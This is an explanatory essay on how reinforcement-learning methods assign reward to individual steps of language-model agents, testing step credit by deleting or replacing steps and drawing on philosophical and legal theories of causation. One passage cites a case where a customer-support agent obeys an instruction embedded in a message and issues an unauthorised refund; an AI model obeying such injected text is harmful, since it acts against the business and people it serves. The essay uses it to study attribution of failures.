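# Redundancy, preemption and off-distribution ablations in counterfactual tests of agent step credit

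## How a step earns credit and how removal tests it

Step credit is the share of a final reward that a training method assigns to one step of an AI agent's work. The agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step, it writes a message or calls a tool, the environment returns an observation (such as a search result or an error message), and the model chooses its next step based on everything so far. Often nobody scores the work until the end. To check whether a step earned its credit, researchers remove or replace it and see whether the outcome changes. This kind of test is called an ablation. Its result can mislead, because removing a step that mattered a great deal can leave the outcome unchanged.

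### One reward, many steps

A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of steps and observations, ending in an outcome. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next step. A language model's policy is a probability distribution from which the model samples, so the same agent in the same situation may open different pages on different occasions. In *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit methods for language models, Chenchen Zhang puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per run. The reward for a whole run is often a single number for success or failure, so researchers call it sparse.

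The crudest training methods give every step in a run the same credit. In the simplest form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, the model attempts a task several times, and the group's average reward is subtracted from the reward of each attempt. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and one of four attempts succeeds. Every token in the successful run gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whether it was part of the decisive tool choice or the output's formatting. Every token in the three failures gets −0.25. Chenchen Zhang notes that a wrong tool call on turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

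These errors tend to average out over enough runs, because a useful step turns up more often in successes than in failures, but the number of runs needed can be very large. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that, under sparse outcome rewards, the training update's signal-to-noise ratio falls exponentially as the task gets longer. In the paper's simulated task, a single success took over 12 million samples. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrajEvolve* that uniform credit also encourages redundant steps. If an agent wanders into the bathroom on its way to the cabinet and still completes the task, training reinforces the detour too.

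So there is good reason to divide the reward more finely, an idea older than language-model agents. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and credited each step with the change in the prediction at that step. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when an agent picks up a key, that step gets 0.4. They also proved that redistributing reward within a run leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the total stays the same, so a poor division slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

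Some newer methods lack that guarantee. *AttnSR* (2026) derives credit from the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next. The method follows these weights backward from the final step and gives extra reward, or an extra penalty, to the earlier steps they lead to. On ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks, it raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 91.2% to 97.1%. A control that assigned the extra reward by position in the run reached 92.3%, so where the reward goes does seem to matter. This doesn't show that the steps with high attention caused the successes, and *AttnSR* claims only that attention is a heuristic signal of relevance. The extra rewards also change the run's total reward, so misplaced credit could in principle change which policy training favours.

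### Changing a step and comparing outcomes

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives an example of how hard it is to find the responsible step by reading a transcript. A customer-support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before, though it is the step a reader would most likely blame. Shah reports that in 2025, the best of the language models that read transcripts to find the responsible step picked the right one about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark. The alternative is to intervene on a step and see whether the outcome changes.

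Lawyers call this reasoning the but-for test, under which something counts as a cause only if the outcome would have differed without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) said the test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. In the Court's example, a car accident happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn.

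Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the test formally. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some other value x′ such that, had X taken the value x′, the outcome would not have occurred. This defines actual causes, which are events that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion, rather than general tendencies such as "smoking causes cancer". For a light switch, x′ can only be the other position, but an agent's step has an enormous number of alternatives, and whoever runs the test has to choose which to use.

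Because the policy is random, the thing to compare is usually an average over many attempts:

effect of a step = average reward with the step kept − average reward with the step changed

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, give the deletion version of this formula and rank evidence from executed interventions above evidence from proxies such as a model's estimate of progress. Chenchen Zhang gives a more general version, in which the experimenter has to state what replaces the step and how the run continues afterwards. Changing either one defines a different quantity, which is easy to overlook when two papers both report "the" credit of a step.

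The replacement step is whatever goes in place of the tested step. In a deletion, it is nothing or a blank. Otherwise, it may be a fresh sample from the same policy, an alternative the experimenter chose, or a step known to be correct. Shah uses the fresh sample as the basic case, and also allows the experimenter to force a particular action, alter an observation, edit the history or swap in a different model.

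The result also depends on how the experimenter combines several replacements. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from failed runs, has a language model propose three corrected versions of a step, and counts the step as responsible if at least one turns the failure into a success. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) compares the original action with the average over four alternatives. Suppose one alternative always succeeds and the others always fail. The first rule gives the step full responsibility if that alternative is among the three proposals, while under the second rule it raises the average only to 0.25. The first rule is close to Halpern's "some other value", and the second is closer to comparing the original choice with a typical one.

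Removal tests also differ in how they handle the steps after the removed one. A recorded continuation keeps the agent's later steps from the original run. Wen and colleagues use this method. They remove an action from a successful run, drop any later actions that have become impossible (such as taking clothes out of a cabinet that is still shut), and play the remaining actions in the environment. In a fresh continuation, the policy chooses the later steps anew. Haiyue Zhang and Shah both use fresh continuations. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a study of reasoning models, does too, replacing a reasoning step with a corrupted one and regenerating everything after it.

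Neither continuation is correct in general. A fresh continuation lets the agent notice the removal and compensate for it. A small effect then means that the agent could often manage without the step, though it may still have relied on the step in the original run. A recorded continuation prevents the agent from compensating, so it can expose a cause that a backup would have hidden. However, the resulting run contains actions that the agent chose for a different situation, and the agent might never have produced such a run by itself.

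### Two sources and one answer

In an invented example, an agent has to find a fact that appears in two sources, A and B. It always writes its answer from what it has read. The answer is right with probability 0.9 if the agent has read at least one source, and 0.1 if it has read neither. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward equals the probability of a right answer.

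In Run 1 the agent reads A, then reads B, then answers.

In Run 2 the agent reads only A and answers. At the step where it read A, the policy had other options:

| Possible step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Read A | 0.5 |
| Read B | 0.3 |
| Do something uninformative | 0.2 |

After an uninformative step, the agent reads a source with probability 0.8 and otherwise answers immediately. These probabilities matter only when the reading in Run 2 has to be replaced, and the effect depends on the replacement.

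Run 1 already contains a puzzle. Delete one reading, keep the other as a recorded continuation, and let the agent write its answer from whatever it has now read:

| Version of Run 1 | Sources read | Chance of a right answer | Effect of the deleted step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it happened | A and B | 0.9 | |
| Without the reading of A | B | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Without the reading of B | A | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

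Each reading scores zero because removing it makes no difference while the other stays. But the agent's success depends on having read at least one source, since an agent that has read neither is right one time in ten. The zero therefore doesn't measure how much a step contributed, and cutting both readings because each scored zero would leave an agent that mostly gets the answer wrong.

Deleting the reading of B from Run 1 leaves exactly Run 2, which the policy produces without intervention. Deleting the reading of A instead leaves an equally ordinary run in which the agent reads B and answers. The zeros therefore come from the redundancy alone.

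A method in the style of RUDDER would divide the credit differently. The predicted chance of success rises to 0.9 when the agent reads A and stays at 0.9 when it reads B, so A gets some credit and B gets none. This division favours whichever source the agent read first, which is open to objection but defensible. If a researcher graded the method by single deletions, the credit for A would look like an error.

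The test depends on the agent rewriting its answer after a reading is deleted. If the test kept the original answer word for word, deleting a reading could never change the outcome, whatever the agent had learned from it. Wen and colleagues face this problem with actions that only gather information. Replaying the other recorded actions cannot show whether such an action was necessary, so they test only actions that change the environment and label the information-gathering ones necessary by default.

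The top row of the table for Run 1 shows a probability of success, 0.9, whereas a log of the run would record only success or failure. If Run 1 happened to succeed, comparing the recorded 1 with the edited runs' average of 0.9 would wrongly credit the deleted reading step with 0.1. If the run failed by bad luck, the same comparison would give −0.9, as though reading the source had done serious harm. Haiyue Zhang avoids this error by executing the original action again, as many times as each alternative, instead of using the logged outcome.

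Real tests can have the same structure as Run 1. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results, keeps everything before that point, and reruns the agent from there. If one of the nine remaining documents states the same fact, the deletion may well not hurt the agent's performance, even if the agent relied heavily on the deleted document the first time.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a formal but-for test for agents that make decisions in sequence, and concludes that the test is not enough to define a cause in that setting. For step credit, the test can mislead in four ways. Another step may have had the same effect, as in Run 1, so that deleting either one changes nothing (overdetermination). A backup may take over after the deletion, which is the problem of preemption.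 *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) describes how, once the actual cause is removed, a later action that it had preempted can still produce the effect. The edited run may be off-distribution, meaning that the policy would never or almost never produce it, and then the outcome may reflect the unusual history more than the value of the step. Finally, the result may depend on the replacement step, so that the same reading of A looks important when compared with a blank but unimportant when compared with a reading of B.

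## Overdetermination and preemption in the philosophy of causation

Both readings in Run 1 score zero because of overdetermination, a problem familiar to philosophers and lawyers. In one example, two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The forest would still burn if one match were removed, so neither match is a but-for cause of the fire, even though the matches plainly started it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) uses this example to argue for a broader definition of cause. It also describes a case of preemption, in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Without fire A, fire B would have burned the house down, but many juries would still call fire A the actual cause.

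Each definition of causation proposed to handle overdetermination and preemption specifies what to hold fixed while changing the suspected cause. Anyone who deletes a step from an agent's run also has to choose what to hold fixed.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

The best-known counterfactual theory of causation is David Lewis's. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) defines an event e as causally dependent on an event c when c passes the but-for test for e. c is a cause of e if e depends on c, or if a chain of dependences connects them, as when d depends on c and e depends on d. This definition makes causation transitive, even though dependence need not be.

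Lewis determines what would have happened by comparing possible worlds by their overall similarity to ours. "Without c, e would not have occurred" is true if some world with neither event is closer to ours than any world that has e without c. The closest world normally matches ours until just before c, then departs through a small violation of our laws of nature. We therefore can't infer from the absence of c that whatever led to c would also have been absent. Ablations follow the same convention when they keep the history before the tested step and change only the step.

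The chains are meant to handle preemption. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) illustrates them with a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have fired without it. But the death does depend on the bullet in flight. If the bullet had vanished halfway, the supervisor would still have held back, because the trainee had fired, and the victim would have lived. The bullet's flight depends on the trainee's shot, so a chain runs from the shot to the death, while none runs from the supervisor. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the backup process never starts.

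Late preemption is harder to handle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives a moment earlier and shatters it. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have shattered the bottle instead, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her throw, and no chain of dependence connects the two. The 1973 definition therefore implies that her throw isn't a cause, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

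Lewis later replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if small changes in when and how the first happens would change when and how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the bottle would have broken slightly earlier, while small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Hitchcock points out that this account requires a judgement about which changes are too remote to count. A further problem for agents is that a reward that records only success or failure has no "when and how" to influence.

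Lewis gave no verdict on symmetrical overdetermination. In a footnote, he called such cases useless as tests because he lacked firm naive opinions about them. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it doesn't help someone decide which steps of Run 1 to reward.

### Why a chain is not enough

McHugh (2020), in *Analysing Causation*, quotes Ned Hall's remark that the transitivity of causation "seems to many a bedrock datum". Hall also gave one of the best-known cases against it, which Hitchcock reports. A boulder breaks loose and rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. If causation were transitive, the boulder's fall would be a cause of the hiker's survival.

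An agent could do the same thing. Suppose it deletes a configuration file by mistake, notices the mistake, restores the file and passes its tests. The restoration depended on the deletion, and passing the tests depended on the restoration. A method that passed credit back along the chain would reward the agent for deleting the file.

A determined defender can keep transitivity. L. A. Paul does so for a similar case by separating aspects of an event, so that what the first event affects is not the aspect that produces the final outcome. Hitchcock doesn't claim to have refuted such moves. He argues that nobody needs them, because preemption has a simpler treatment. Write T, S and V for whether the trainee shoots, the supervisor shoots and the victim dies, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

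- T = 1
- S = not T
- V = T or S

The trainee's shot affects the death directly and also through the supervisor, and the two effects cancel. We can isolate the direct route by holding the supervisor at what she actually did (S = 0) and setting T to 0, which gives V = 0. Hitchcock calls a route active if the outcome changes under this kind of test, with variables on the other routes held at their actual values. He takes a cause to be an event with an active route to its effect.

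The boulder has no active route to the hiker's survival. If we hold the hiker's ducking fixed, the hiker survives with or without the boulder. The route through ducking leaves nothing else to hold fixed, and if there were no boulder, the hiker would survive without ducking.

The answer changes if we add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable at "yes" and suppose the boulder never fell, the hiker sees nothing coming, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall now counts as a cause of survival. Hitchcock admits that this reasoning is correct but bizarre. He replies that a model should leave out possibilities too far-fetched to take seriously, such as a boulder that appears in mid-air without having fallen.

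The same thing can happen in a test of an agent. In the file example, an experimenter could remove the step that deletes the file but still keep the file missing when the tests begin. The agent then has no mistake to notice, so it doesn't restore the file, and it fails. This makes the deletion look helpful, and the experimenter can't tell from the arithmetic that the run is off-distribution.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

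Halpern and Pearl turned the idea of holding things fixed into a general definition of causation. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a full setting of them is called a context. The equations determine the other variables, which are called endogenous. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and working out the consequences.

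In the original version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model and context if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. There are also an alternative value x′ for X and a setting w′ for W such that (a) with X at x′ and W at w′, the outcome would not occur, and (b) with X back at x and W still at w′, the outcome would occur, even after resetting any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
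- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the other conditions. X can be a group of variables, and this condition removes irrelevant extras.

AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, which may differ from what actually happened. In the two-match example, we can suppose that the second arsonist didn't drop a match. The fire then depends on the first match, so the first match is a cause, and the same argument works for the second.

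AC2(b) limits this freedom. In a model of Suzy and Billy with variables for each throw and each hit, Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Suzy's throw is a cause, because the shattering depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw isn't a cause, even though the shattering depends on it if Suzy doesn't throw. AC2(b) also requires the bottle to break in that case when Billy throws and we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, which is no. The bottle stays whole because neither rock hits it.

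The original definition still lets in some odd causes. In a case from Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. If B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on A's loading the gun, so the loading counts as a cause even though B never fired. Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 to exclude this. The revision didn't help with another case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. If there had been poison, the drinker's survival would have depended on the antidote, so the antidote still counts as a cause of survival.

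Halpern's 2015 modification removes the freedom altogether. AC1 and AC3 stay, and a single requirement replaces AC2:

- **Modified AC2.** There are a set W of variables and an alternative value x′ such that, with W held at its actual values and X set to x′, the outcome would not occur.

The set W, its actual values and the alternative x′ form the witness that X = x was a cause. If W is empty, this is the plain but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw has no witness, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. The definition also gives the right verdicts on A and C in the prisoner case, since we can no longer suppose that B fired.

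### The verdicts on Run 1 and Run 2

Let A and B record whether the agent reads each source, and let K be 1 if it reads at least one, so that K = A or B. The chance of a right answer depends only on K, so we treat K as the outcome for now.

In Run 1, both A and B are 1. If we set A to 0, B stays at 1 whether or not we hold it there, and so does K. There is therefore no witness for A alone, and by the same argument none for B alone. Setting both to 0 makes K = 0, and setting only one does not, so the pair is minimal. Under the modified definition, the two readings are jointly a cause of the success and each is part of a cause. Under the original definition, each reading is a cause by itself, because the contingency may include deleting the other. In practice, both definitions require a run without either reading.

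The label "part of a cause" seems to understate the role of a reading that would have been enough alone, and Halpern concedes that the older verdict is arguably a point in favour of the older definitions. But the modified definition distinguishes two readings that were each sufficient from two that were both necessary, because it counts each necessary reading as a cause outright. This matters to anyone shortening runs, who can safely cut one of two redundant readings but neither of two necessary ones.

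In run 2, what the policy does after losing the reading of A depends partly on chance, so we assume for now that it would have read B. The equations are then A = 1, B = not A and K = A or B, which have the same form as those for the trainee and the supervisor. If we delete the reading of A and let the other variables follow, the agent reads B and K stays at 1. If we instead hold B at its actual value, 0, and delete the reading of A, K falls to 0. Reading A is therefore a cause, with "B was not read" as the witness.

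| Event | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading A in Run 1 | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Reading A in Run 2, with B as the backup | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Suzy's throw | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Antidote without poison | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |

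A recorded continuation of Run 2 implements this witness, because the rest of the run never reads B. But the definition lets us hold any set of variables fixed, while a recorded continuation fixes all the later steps, which can also hide causes. In one of Halpern's models, A causes both B and C, and either of them is enough to cause D. D depends on A in the ordinary but-for sense, but the dependence disappears if we hold C fixed while changing A. Halpern uses this case against Hitchcock's definition, which tests one causal route at a time and so fails to count A as a cause. An agent that finds a password and then uses it in two redundant ways would pose the same problem for recorded continuations.

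Hitchcock's paper also suggests an objection to the verdict on Run 2. In one example, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. If we use separate variables for a left-hand push and a right-hand push, and hold fixed that he didn't push with his right, the bite counts as a cause of the explosion. Hitchcock rejects that model because the two pushes are versions of one event and belong in one variable. Similarly, reading B was an option at the step where the agent read A, so "B was not read" may only redescribe the choice of A, leaving nothing separate to hold fixed.

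The reply depends on the test. If the experimenter deletes the reading of A and gives the agent another turn, reading B on that turn is a later, separate event, and the witness is still valid. If the experimenter replaces the reading of A with another action in the same step, a single variable with several values is the better model, and the verdict depends on which values we allow. Replacing it with a reading of B doesn't change K, whereas replacing it with an uninformative step followed by an immediate answer leaves K at 0.

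Which steps count as causes in Run 1 also depends on the variables in the model. Halpern adds variables to the forest-fire case for whether lightning alone, a match alone or both together started the fire. When the lightning and the match are both present, holding the two "alone" variables at 0 makes the lightning and the match each an outright cause. If he adds only the variable "match without lightning", the lightning becomes the sole cause. In Run 1, a variable for "B without A" would give all the causal credit to A, much as the RUDDER-style division did.

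The full version of *Causes and Explanations* accepts that two closely related models can give different answers about whether C caused E. Halpern calls this a feature, because someone who builds a model with variables that describe the mechanism must care about the mechanism. I think a reader may accept that and still want to see the list of variables before trusting a verdict.

### A policy that samples

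Lewis, Hitchcock, and Halpern and Pearl all work with deterministic models. In Halpern and Pearl's models, the context and the equations together determine every other variable, and any probabilities are assigned to contexts. To apply their definition to a sampling policy, we therefore have to include every random draw by the policy and the environment in the context. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the issue for a self-driving car by assuming that only the environment varies.

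In Run 2, one draw determines what the agent does if the reading of A is removed. Suppose it chooses among its other options in their original proportions. It reads B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and does something uninformative with probability 0.4, in which case it later reads a source with probability 0.8. The probability of a backup reading is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The reading of A preempted a backup in those contexts, and in the other 8% it was an ordinary but-for cause of the agent having read anything. The reading of A counts as a cause either way, as long as we may hold the absence of a backup reading fixed.

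The random draw behind the answer raises a harder problem. Suppose Run 2 ended in a right answer, and we want to know whether this success needed the source. Suppose also that the agent draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers correctly if the number is below 0.9 with a source, or below 0.1 without one. Since the run succeeded, the number was below 0.9, and the source made the difference if the number was also at least 0.1. The probability of that is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the edited run uses a fresh, independent draw, it fails with probability 0.9. If it reuses the original draw, but under a different rule where every draw that succeeds without a source fails with one, it fails with probability 1.

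The policy's probabilities fit all three accounts, so more sampling cannot show which is correct. Anyone making a claim about what caused a particular success therefore has to specify how the random draws carry over from the actual run to the edited one. The average effect avoids this problem because it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in all three accounts, but it describes the agent's tendencies, not what caused this success.

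Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, point out that it's easy to confuse fixing the context with fixing the facts, because in a deterministic model the context determines every fact. When the mechanisms are random, fixing the context can leave a variable's value open, so holding that variable at its actual value is a separate decision.

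Their method averages over many possible witnesses instead of searching for one. The search is computationally hard because checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, as Halpern proves, and a run of 64 steps has 2⁶³ sets of other steps to hold fixed. Their example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. She would still be rejected if only her gender changed, because she would fail the credit check, or if only her credit score changed, because the bank wouldn't check it. Neither therefore passes the but-for test. If we hold fixed that she never failed a check, her gender becomes the cause.

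Averaging can let many uninformative witnesses outweigh the one that reveals the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that under certain conditions the score is still positive exactly when there is a cause under Halpern's definition. But a positive score can be very small, and random sampling may miss a rare witness.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Another tradition defines causes in terms of sufficient conditions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house without flammable material nearby, but together they suffice, and the short circuit is a necessary part of that combination. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the same idea into the NESS test ("necessary element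 of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it.

The NESS test counts both reading A and reading B as causes of K = 1 in Run 1, without appealing to joint causes or contingencies. Reading A and the agent's ability to use what it reads form a set that is sufficient for K = 1, and the set is not sufficient without the reading. The same is true of reading B.

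Lewis thought that analyses of this type would confuse causes with preempted backups. Billy's throw, for example, also seems to belong to a sufficient set. Wright answers that every condition in the set must actually have held. Billy's throw is sufficient only together with an intact bottle when his rock arrives, and the bottle had already shattered by then. This answer works, but only if the conditions are described in enough detail to include the state of the bottle at that moment.

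In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) considers a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Any sufficient set that includes Jane's half must also include Julie's dose, which is lethal on its own, so Jane isn't a cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result. But if Julie's only alternative in the model is to give half a dose, that definition makes Jane part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and proposes understanding causes as contributions, which makes Jane a cause in both models.

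Halpern gives a case with the same structure. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under his modified definition, only the first company is a cause. He doubts there is a clearly right answer and suggests leaving the second company's share to a measure of blame. That seems reasonable for lawsuits, but the definition of cause alone doesn't determine how to divide credit when one step supplied half the evidence and another supplied all of it.

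The two traditions are closer than they look. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) bases a definition of causation on the NESS test and gives conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had discussed. Sander Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition (2021) combines the two traditions more directly. It keeps the sufficient set and adds, roughly, that some alternative to the cause would not have produced the same outcome by the same route or part of it. Under this definition, the boulder's fall does not count as a cause of the hiker's survival in Hitchcock's simple model, because the boulder staying put is also sufficient for the hiker to survive.

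### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far give only a yes or a no, but reward is a quantity. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) builds on the original definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that we have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

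If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. In Run 1, each reading has responsibility 1/2, because the other reading has to be removed before it becomes decisive. In Run 2, reading A has responsibility 1, because the witness holds B at its actual value and changes nothing else.

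The value for Run 2 depends on accepting that witness. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem for Suzy. Her responsibility is 1 if we allow a situation where she doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. Billy's aim is perfect by assumption, so we may prefer to disallow this. The shattering then depends on Suzy only if Billy doesn't throw, which takes one change, so her responsibility drops to 1/2. For an agent that would certainly have read B, the corresponding change might be to remove B from the search results, and the responsibility of reading A would also drop to 1/2. Forbidding unnatural runs therefore changes the measured responsibility as well as making the test cleaner.

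*Blame*, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is responsibility averaged over the situations that someone considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, that one has responsibility 1 for the death and the rest have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has blame 1/10. Probability-weighted contexts could play the same role for a sampling agent. A step's blame would then reflect the good or bad outcomes it could have led to, regardless of how the run went.

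*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises an objection about overlapping groups. Suppose players 1 and 3 could together have changed the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3, but no player could have done so alone. Everyone's smallest group has two members, so all three get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Player 3 would then get 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

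The degree of responsibility is for comparing models, such as an 11–0 vote and a 6–5 vote, whereas the Shapley-based value is for dividing responsibility among the players within one model. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. It is poorly suited to dividing a fixed reward, because the responsibilities need not add up to 1. After the 6–5 vote, they add up to 6.

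### Contrasts and normal alternatives

Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) proposes that causal claims are incomplete until we name the alternatives, so that their full form is "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". Hitchcock's dog example shows the appeal of this view. The bite made no difference to the explosion compared with no bite, since the terrorist would have used his right hand, but it did make a difference compared with a mauling that left him unable to press anything.

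In Run 2, reading A rather than B did not raise the chance of a right answer, but reading A rather than answering with no source raised it by 0.8. These claims don't conflict. However, people often make causal claims without naming a contrast, and a training method needs one number per step. A contrastivist can reply that context normally supplies the missing alternative. In an experiment, the replacement step supplies it, so a result that reports the replacement is complete. Schaffer's theory still doesn't determine which contrast should earn the reward.

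*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) chooses among alternatives by ranking possible worlds according to their normality, which covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Some pairs of worlds may be left unranked. A world can serve as a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Causes are graded by the normality of their best witness, and the more normal that witness is, the more willing people should be to call something a cause.

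*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) illustrates the ranking with a professor and an assistant who each take a pen, leaving none for someone who needs one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. A world where the professor takes no pen is more normal than the actual one, so it can be used to show that the professor was a cause. A world where only the assistant takes no pen is less normal, so it can't be used to show that the assistant was a cause, although the shortage depended equally on both.

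The ranking also helps with a case where every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong answer. An assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already put in the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. The witness is a world where the assassin adds poison without any antidote in the coffee. This contradicts the story, and Halpern argues that the world is too abnormal to use.

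Critics worry that this makes causation subjective. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that it adds a subjective element but don't see that as a problem. On their view, the equations are the objective core, and judgements about actual causes go beyond it.

One could replace the subjective ranking with the agent's own policy probabilities, but this creates a difficulty in Run 2. The agent takes an uninformative step and then answers at once with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while it reads A with probability 0.5. If rarity makes a world abnormal, the ranking could exclude the comparison that shows what the source contributed. The policy does produce that run, though rarely. A witness where the agent would have read B but something stopped it is even stranger. Using the ranking only to grade causes, and not to exclude any, would still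 count reading A as a cause, but with a weaker grade.

Failed runs create the opposite problem. Halpern reports an objection by Schumacher in which a train can take either of two tracks, both blocked. An engineer flips the switch to send it down one of them. Under the original definition, the flip counts as a cause of the train not arriving, because the train would have arrived on the other track if that track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the normality ranking does not exclude this witness. The modified definition does, because the other track was in fact blocked. When a usually reliable agent fails, the actual run is already abnormal, so a rule that admits any witness at least as normal as that run may exclude very little.

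## Proofs about what deleting or replacing a step measures

Schaffer's contrastive theory leaves open which alternative should set a step's reward. Researchers who train teams of agents have had to choose one, and some have proved what follows from the choice. Their proofs concern average effects, so they apply directly to a policy that samples. Different replacements can give the same step very different amounts of credit and still train the agent the same way on average, unless the replacement depends on which step the agent took.

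### From default actions to averages

When many agents act at once and share one reward, each has trouble separating its own contribution from everyone else's. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed giving each agent a payoff of its own. The idea became known as the difference reward:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

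The subtracted term is the same whatever the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, note that this holds for every default. The default does affect how much noise from the other agents remains in the payoff. Under some approximations, it is best to subtract the average over the agent's possible actions, which gives what they call the "aristocrat utility". Because that average can be hard to compute, they also offer the "wonderful life utility", which subtracts the result of one preset action. In their test, each of 100 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that learned from the team's reward struggled, and those that learned from the aristocrat utility did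 best.

A preset action of zero amounts to a deletion. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* compares it to a world in which the agent "had never existed". That paper's calculation also sets to zero everything the agent's action affected and leaves the rest unchanged. In Run 2, this would delete the answer along with the reading of A. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that designers should choose the preset value that makes learning easiest, but uses zero for simplicity.

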